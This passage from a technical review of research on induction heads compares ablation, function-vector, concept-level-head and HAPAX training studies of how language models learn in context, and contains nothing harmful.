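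If induction heads cause the jump in the token-loss difference, one-layer models with these "smeared keys" should show the jump, and deeper models might show it sooner. The one-layer model did go through a phase change, and the two-layer model did so earlier than an ordinary two-layer model.

This is better evidence than timing alone, but the researchers built smeared-key models with only one or two layers. They concluded that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large gain in in-context learning, and that larger models may well use other mechanisms too. Smearing also changes more than induction, because it lets every head take the preceding token into account. A one-layer model could, for example, learn to attend to a particular pair of neighbouring words.

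Aoyama and Wilcox tried the opposite intervention and penalised two-layer models for copying during training. The models formed almost no induction heads and ended with a lower token-loss difference. This result also fits the hypothesis, at least in very small models.

### Removing heads one at a time

The authors considered ablations their strongest evidence. They ran more than 50,000, each removing one head from a small model at one of many points in training, and measured how the token-loss difference changed. As in the 2021 test of virtual heads, they fixed all attention patterns at the values recorded in a normal run, but this time they set one head's output to zero.

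In small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all of the token-loss difference from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Removing an induction head also tended to reverse the phase change's effects on individual predictions. But in the six-layer attention-only model, removing one head that was not an induction head had a similar effect late in training. In the six-layer model with MLP layers, removing one of the induction heads changed the token-loss difference in the opposite direction from removing the others.

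The ablations hold attention patterns fixed, so they again miss any effect a head has on where later heads attend. A previous-token head works through that effect, so the ablations attribute the joint contribution of the previous-token head and the induction head to the induction head alone. This matters little for measuring induction heads in the attention-only models, where they form in the last layer. But in the 24- and 40-layer models, most induction heads form in the first half of the network, and the same procedure could miss much of what they do.

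Ablations are also harder to interpret in models with MLP layers. In an attention-only model, all in-context learning has to come from the heads, because the direct path depends only on the current token. With MLP layers, removing a head may disrupt neurons simply because they are tuned to its usual output. An MLP layer may also need only one of two heads, so removing either one alone does little harm. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" concludes that induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning in small attention-only models, but calls the evidence "only suggestive" for models with MLP layers.

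The researchers ran no ablations on the full-scale models because the computation required grows faster than the number of parameters. They estimated that a full set of ablations takes about 21 times as much computation for a model with ten times as many parameters.

Removing most of the other heads increased the token-loss difference. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" attributes this to the damaged model becoming worse at ordinary prediction, which leaves more for the context to improve. A larger difference therefore doesn't always mean a better model.

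### Induction heads that translate and classify

Literal copying could hardly account for most in-context learning in a model that translates and follows instructions. So the authors looked for heads in their 13-billion-parameter model that meet the definition but also do something more abstract. They describe three:

| Head | Prefix matching | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
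| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The translation head handles text that gives the same sentence in English, French and German. In the later versions, the head attends to the word in an earlier version whose translation should come next, skipping back and forth where the word order differs. But it doesn't always raise the logit of the correct translation directly, and its copying score is low for a head that is supposed to copy. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" speculates that later layers process its output further. If so, the head finds the right word and other parts of the model do much of the translating.

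"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tests the pattern-matching head on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3". The number marks whether the line pairs a month with an animal (0), a month with a fruit (1), a colour with an animal (2) or a colour with a fruit (3). At the colon, the head puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same kind, compared with about 25% if it spread its attention evenly over all earlier lines. After "January bird", it attends mainly to "April fish" and not to "grey bird", even though "grey bird" shares a word with "January bird".

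This comes close to few-shot learning, since the prompt never states the rule. But "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" presents these heads because they were interesting, and it never tests whether removing one makes the model's answers worse. It offers the examples only to show that induction heads could plausibly do this kind of work.

### From small models to large ones

The fifth argument is based on how induction heads work. An induction head searches the context for similar cases and copies what came next. A longer context gives it more cases to search, so it should help more at later positions, whatever the model's size. In a two-layer attention-only model, the only other candidate for driving in-context learning seems to be simple copying heads, but one-layer models also have those and don't show the jump. The same circuit could also do more abstract work if its queries and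 keys matched meanings instead of exact tokens. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" couldn't show this in 2022, but Anthropic researchers later found one example, the "Aunt Sally" circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. None of this establishes what share of in-context learning comes from induction heads.

Finally, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" argues from continuity between small and large models. Both small and large models with more than one layer go through the phase change, form induction heads and end with about the same token-loss difference. If large models relied on a different mechanism, one might expect some sign of it in these measurements. The paper acknowledges that this is an argument by analogy, and large models do sometimes behave very differently from small ones. Some of the paper's measurements also differ with size. Models with more than 16 layers contain a few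 heads that match prefixes but have negative copying scores, so they lower the logit of the token they attend to. The paper leaves the purpose of these heads unexplained.

They summarised the strongest evidence for each claim as follows:

| Claim about induction heads | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
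| They contribute the majority | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The paper's "medium" rating seems generous for its evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. That evidence consists of about 15 snapshots per model and an analogy with small models, because the paper includes no ablations of the large models and its smeared-key models had at most two layers.

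The main rival explanation in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" is also hard to rule out with this evidence. During the phase change, a model may be learning the general ability to combine heads in different layers, so that induction heads appear together with many other kinds of composition. A small model has room for few of these, but a large one has many more heads, and the others might together contribute more to in-context learning than the induction heads do. Under this explanation, one-layer models would still show no phase change, and the jump would still coincide with the first induction heads.

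### Why is the measure always about 0.4 nats?

After the phase change, loss at the 500th token is about 0.4 nats lower than at the 50th, both in a two-layer model and in one with 13 billion parameters. Further training doesn't change this gap, and the choice of token positions mattered little. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" presents this as puzzling, because large models are clearly better at using a prompt.

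Part of the explanation is that large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* also found that larger models improve more quickly at early tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model's loss falls from 3.0 at token 50 to 2.6 at token 500, and a large model's from 2.0 to 1.6. The large model is better throughout, but both losses fall by 0.4. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the large model's drop is harder to achieve because it starts from a lower loss. They couldn't explain why the two effects balance so closely, and found the result "strange" rather than "shocking".

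This also weakens the case that induction heads still account for most in-context learning at the end of training. Over 75% of the final difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500 appears during the phase change, but induction heads may not be responsible for that whole share in the finished model. Loss at token 50 keeps falling as training goes on, so loss at token 500 must also fall to keep the difference constant, and new mechanisms could be causing that later fall. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" therefore presents its argument as more solid for the phase change than for the finished model.

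The token-loss difference also varies between kinds of model. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) compared a standard 3-billion-parameter model with one that runs each text through the same block of layers twice, in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*. The second model had the larger difference, even though its loss was higher at both early and late positions.

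## Tests in 2025 and 2026 of what induction heads explain

The 2022 ablations measured changes in the token-loss difference but not in few-shot accuracy, so they did not show whether induction heads also drive few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt measured both in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the prompt's examples demonstrate.

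### Induction heads against function-vector heads

To identify function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt used a method that Todd and colleagues had published in 2024. For a task such as giving the antonym of a word, it has three steps:

1. Give the model prompts with ten correct examples and a new word, and average the head's output over these prompts.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that they no longer demonstrate the task.
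3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt, but replace the head's output with the average from step 1.

The head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

$$S = P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt, output replaced}) - P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

A high score means that the head's average output carries information about the task that the shuffled examples no longer provide. The sum of the average outputs of the top 2% of heads is a "function vector" for the task. In most of the models, adding this vector to the residual stream restored most of the accuracy lost to shuffling.

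The two kinds of head are largely distinct. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% for both scores, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But the scores are correlated, with function-vector heads typically ranking around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so removing the top 10% of heads by induction score also removes many function-vector heads. To separate the two effects, Yin and Steinhardt spared the top 2% of function-vector heads when they ablated induction heads, and vice versa.

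The experiments removed between 1% and 20% of heads, replacing each head's output with its average, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks. Removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. In models above 1 billion parameters, this extra harm almost disappeared when the experiments kept the induction heads that were also top function-vector heads. Removing function-vector heads hurt accuracy badly even when the experiments kept those that were also top induction heads. The gap between the effects of removing the two kinds grew with model size, and the effects were similar only in the smallest model.

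The token-loss difference, by contrast, depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though this gap narrowed as models grew. These results support the 2022 claim about that measure, but not its extension to few-shot learning.

Yin and Steinhardt also followed heads through training in seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction. They conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to the more effective function-vector mechanism. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads did, so induction may contribute to few-shot learning early in training. But some function-vector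 heads never had high induction scores, and the order in which the two kinds of head appeared isn't enough to establish that induction was necessary.

Other heads also stop qualifying as induction heads later in training. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, compared the induction heads present early in training with those present at the end, in three models with about 1 billion active parameters. Of all the heads that qualified at either time, only about a third qualified at both. This is another reason not to assume that evidence from the phase change applies to the finished model.

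### Evidence that induction heads matter more

Crosbie and Shutova, in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-Context Learning* (2025), found that ablating induction heads impairs few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt got the same result when they ablated induction heads without sparing those that were also top function-vector heads. They suggest that earlier studies attributed to induction heads an effect that came from function-vector heads. That is plausible, but the heads they spare in their other ablations may include some that use induction to work out the task. Those ablations therefore show that few-shot learning can work without the remaining induction heads, but not that induction contributes nothing.

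Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, gave three Qwen2.5 models prompts that repeated groups of random tokens, such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a", in random order. Here "c" can come before either "a" or "b", so a head that attends equally to everything that followed an earlier "c" is of little use. Over the course of the prompt, some induction heads in later layers learned to attend to the token from the right kind of group.

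When the researchers set the outputs of all induction heads to zero, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted at chance level. The 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of other heads did little harm.

These heads do more than match a single token. But this is still a repetition task, in which the right answer has usually followed the current token before. Saanum and colleagues did not test few-shot tasks such as translation and did not spare function-vector heads, so their result doesn't contradict Yin and Steinhardt's.

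### Why the two measures disagree

In October 2026, Kapl and colleagues repeated the comparison on three models based on the same 3-billion-parameter design. Besides the standard and looped models, they tested a "grown" model, which started with four layers and gained the rest during training by duplicating blocks of its own layers. In all three models, removing function-vector heads damaged few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while the reverse was true for the token-loss difference.

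Their results also suggest an explanation. When the researchers removed 9% of heads and recorded the increase in loss at each position, the harm from losing function-vector heads levelled off early in the text, while the harm from losing induction heads kept growing. Harm that is equal at tokens 50 and 500 cancels out of the token-loss difference. A hypothetical ablation that raises the loss by 0.3 nats at both tokens leaves the difference unchanged. Another that raises it by 0.1 at token 50 and 0.3 at token 500 lowers the difference by 0.2, although it does less harm overall.

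Similarly, in the standard model, removing function-vector heads raised the loss more than removing induction heads did, even late in the text. The token-loss difference can therefore make induction heads look more important for prediction in general than they are.

The balance also depends on the architecture. When Kapl and colleagues removed a larger share of induction heads, both measures fell further in the grown and looped models than in the standard one.

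### Heads that copy words

The ablations above select induction heads by their attention on repeated random tokens, so they can miss heads that copy in other ways. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole words. They gave a model a repeated passage containing a word of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They took a head's output from the position just before the word's second appearance and inserted it into a run where the word had not appeared earlier. If this made "ax" more likely after "w", the head had probably carried information about the whole word, since its output came from before the "w".

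Feucht and colleagues use the term "concept-level induction heads" for heads that attend to the end of the word they copy. Token-level induction heads attend to the next token instead. Few heads belonged to both groups.

The researchers then removed each group separately from Llama-2-7B and tested the model on lists of ten words, which it had to repeat, translate or replace with synonyms or antonyms. Without its concept-level heads, the model got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy verbatim. Removing the token-level heads stopped it from copying nonsense tokens, but it could still do the other tasks. It could copy English words whichever group was removed. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly, but removing token-level heads from Pythia-6.9B gave less clear results.

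Removing 32 token-level heads made the models paraphrase text they would otherwise have copied exactly. Llama-2-7B changed "in many cases" to "many times", and Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as a list comprehension, a more compact way to build the same list.

Concept-level heads resemble the "fuzzy" induction heads that Olsson and colleagues proposed. They may explain why the 2022 translation head had such a low copying score, since that score only counts copying of the attended token itself. If concept-level heads count as induction heads, induction explains more of in-context learning than Yin and Steinhardt's ablations suggest.

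### Training a model not to copy

Ablation shows what a trained model depends on, but not what it needed in order to learn, so Şahin, Feucht and colleagues intervened during training in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025). Their first attempts failed. When they penalised the attention pattern of induction heads, the model learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position instead. When they reset the weights of every head that began to show the pattern, a 160-million-parameter model formed three times as many induction heads as usual.

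Şahin and colleagues then changed which tokens count towards the loss. Their method, HAPAX, is named after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once. It ignores the loss on any token that completes a pair of adjacent tokens already seen in the context. In the sequence A B C A B, the second B doesn't count, although the model still reads it as input. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model this way and an ordinary one on the same 41.7 billion tokens. HAPAX ignored the loss on 13.2 billion of them, or 31.7%.

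This removes the benefit of copying and also discourages induction, because on every token that still counts toward the loss, copying whatever followed the current token earlier gives the wrong answer.

By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at continuing a repeated random sequence was 66% below the ordinary model's. Only one of its 128 heads ever scored above 80% for prefix matching, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, and there was no sudden rise. Six of its ten strongest prefix-matching heads lowered the probability of the token they should have copied.

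To check whether HAPAX copied poorly simply because ignoring so many tokens left it less to learn from, the researchers trained a third model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, this model continued random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for HAPAX. The choice of tokens therefore caused the drop, at least over the first quarter of training.

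The main question was whether the model could still learn from examples. Şahin and colleagues gave both models five examples each of 34 tasks that call for an answer not contained in the query, such as naming a country's capital. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples and a model can copy it. In a second test, the researchers therefore used only examples with other answers. Average accuracy, in per cent, was:

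| Tasks | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer kept out | HAPAX, answer kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and spelling (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying or answering whole passages (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

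Neither overall comparison is quite fair, because the first favours a model that copies answers from the examples and the second favours one that avoids them. In the second, every answer in the examples is wrong for the query. When the researchers kept the right answer out of the examples in a sentiment task, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 2.7%, while the HAPAX model's rose from 17.4% to 36.8%.

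Keeping the answer out made almost no difference on the tasks on word forms, word meanings and translation, so these tasks are more informative. The HAPAX model did better on both groups. It also began to improve on the 34 tasks at about the same point in training as the ordinary model, and it still developed function-vector and concept-level heads. A sudden phase change and strong token-level copying therefore seem unnecessary for this kind of few-shot learning.

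The results for the token-loss difference were very different. In two further runs, the ordinary models' difference rose to 0.45 nats and settled at 0.42, close to the 2022 figure. The HAPAX models' difference stayed near zero and later became negative, meaning that they predicted later tokens worse than earlier ones. Şahin and colleagues then recalculated the measure using only texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. The ordinary model's sudden jump disappeared, and its difference was no larger than the HAPAX model's. This is strong evidence that induction causes the jump Olsson and colleagues observed, and that the jump mostly reflects literal copying.

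Literal copying is still useful for ordinary text. After 5,000 steps, the HAPAX model's loss on held-out text was 3.76, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model and 2.70 for the one with random masking. The gap overstates how much copying normally contributes, because part of it must come from the pressure against copying.

The main comparison uses only one training run per method. Two further runs used different random seeds, numerical precision and hardware, but showed the same broad pattern. So did a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models, where accuracy was 25.2% for HAPAX and 23.0% for ordinary training. With the answer kept out, the figures were 30.3% and 18.4%. All these models are small by current standards, and their accuracy is low, especially at translation. The HAPAX model also kept some ability to copy, so a weaker form of induction could still have helped it develop other abilities.

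A stricter version of HAPAX also ignored the loss on a token when the earlier pair was merely similar, which excluded 52.5% of tokens and reduced copying by 89%. Accuracy on the 34 tasks fell to 10.9%, or 12.8% with the answer kept out, both below the ordinary model's. Şahin and colleagues think this version discarded too much useful training signal. But they did not run a control that masked as many tokens at random, so some of the tasks may depend on fuzzy copying. Translation is an exception, since its accuracy rose to 7.9%.

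### What sets the timing of the phase change

Aoyama and colleagues, whose formula predicts the timing from batch size and text length, also studied which data produce induction heads at all. They trained small models on artificial text with controlled amounts of repetition. Two quantities mattered. Frequency is how often a token A reappears after an earlier A B, and reliability is how often B then follows again. The boundary between models that formed induction heads and models that didn't was roughly

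$$\text{reliability} \approx 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

By this formula, a frequency of 0.9 requires a reliability of about 0.16, while a frequency of 0.01 requires about 0.89. At a reliability of 0.1, heads never formed, no matter how often the first token reappeared. This fits the HAPAX result, because HAPAX reduces reliability to zero on the tokens that count toward the loss.

In natural text, more repetition made induction heads stronger but did not make them form significantly earlier. With texts of 16 tokens or fewer, they did not form.

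Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced induction heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters to individual training samples. They used gradients to estimate how much each sample contributed to a head's induction score, then retrained the models with some samples removed or repeated. Removing the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, delayed the heads or weakened them for a time. Repeating those samples made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating random samples had little effect. Many of the influential samples were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and meaningless strings.

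These changes shifted in-context learning in the same direction, which Chen and colleagues present as causal evidence that induction heads support it. But their measure of in-context learning was closely related to the token-loss difference, so the result doesn't extend to few-shot learning.

Chen and colleagues also found that no special batch of data triggers the phase change. Influential samples were spread evenly through training, and samples from earlier or later stages could replace those from the window when the heads form. Induction scores rose noticeably even when the researchers randomly masked 95% of the samples in that window. They conclude that the heads develop as training data steadily accumulates, and that repetitive text speeds this up.
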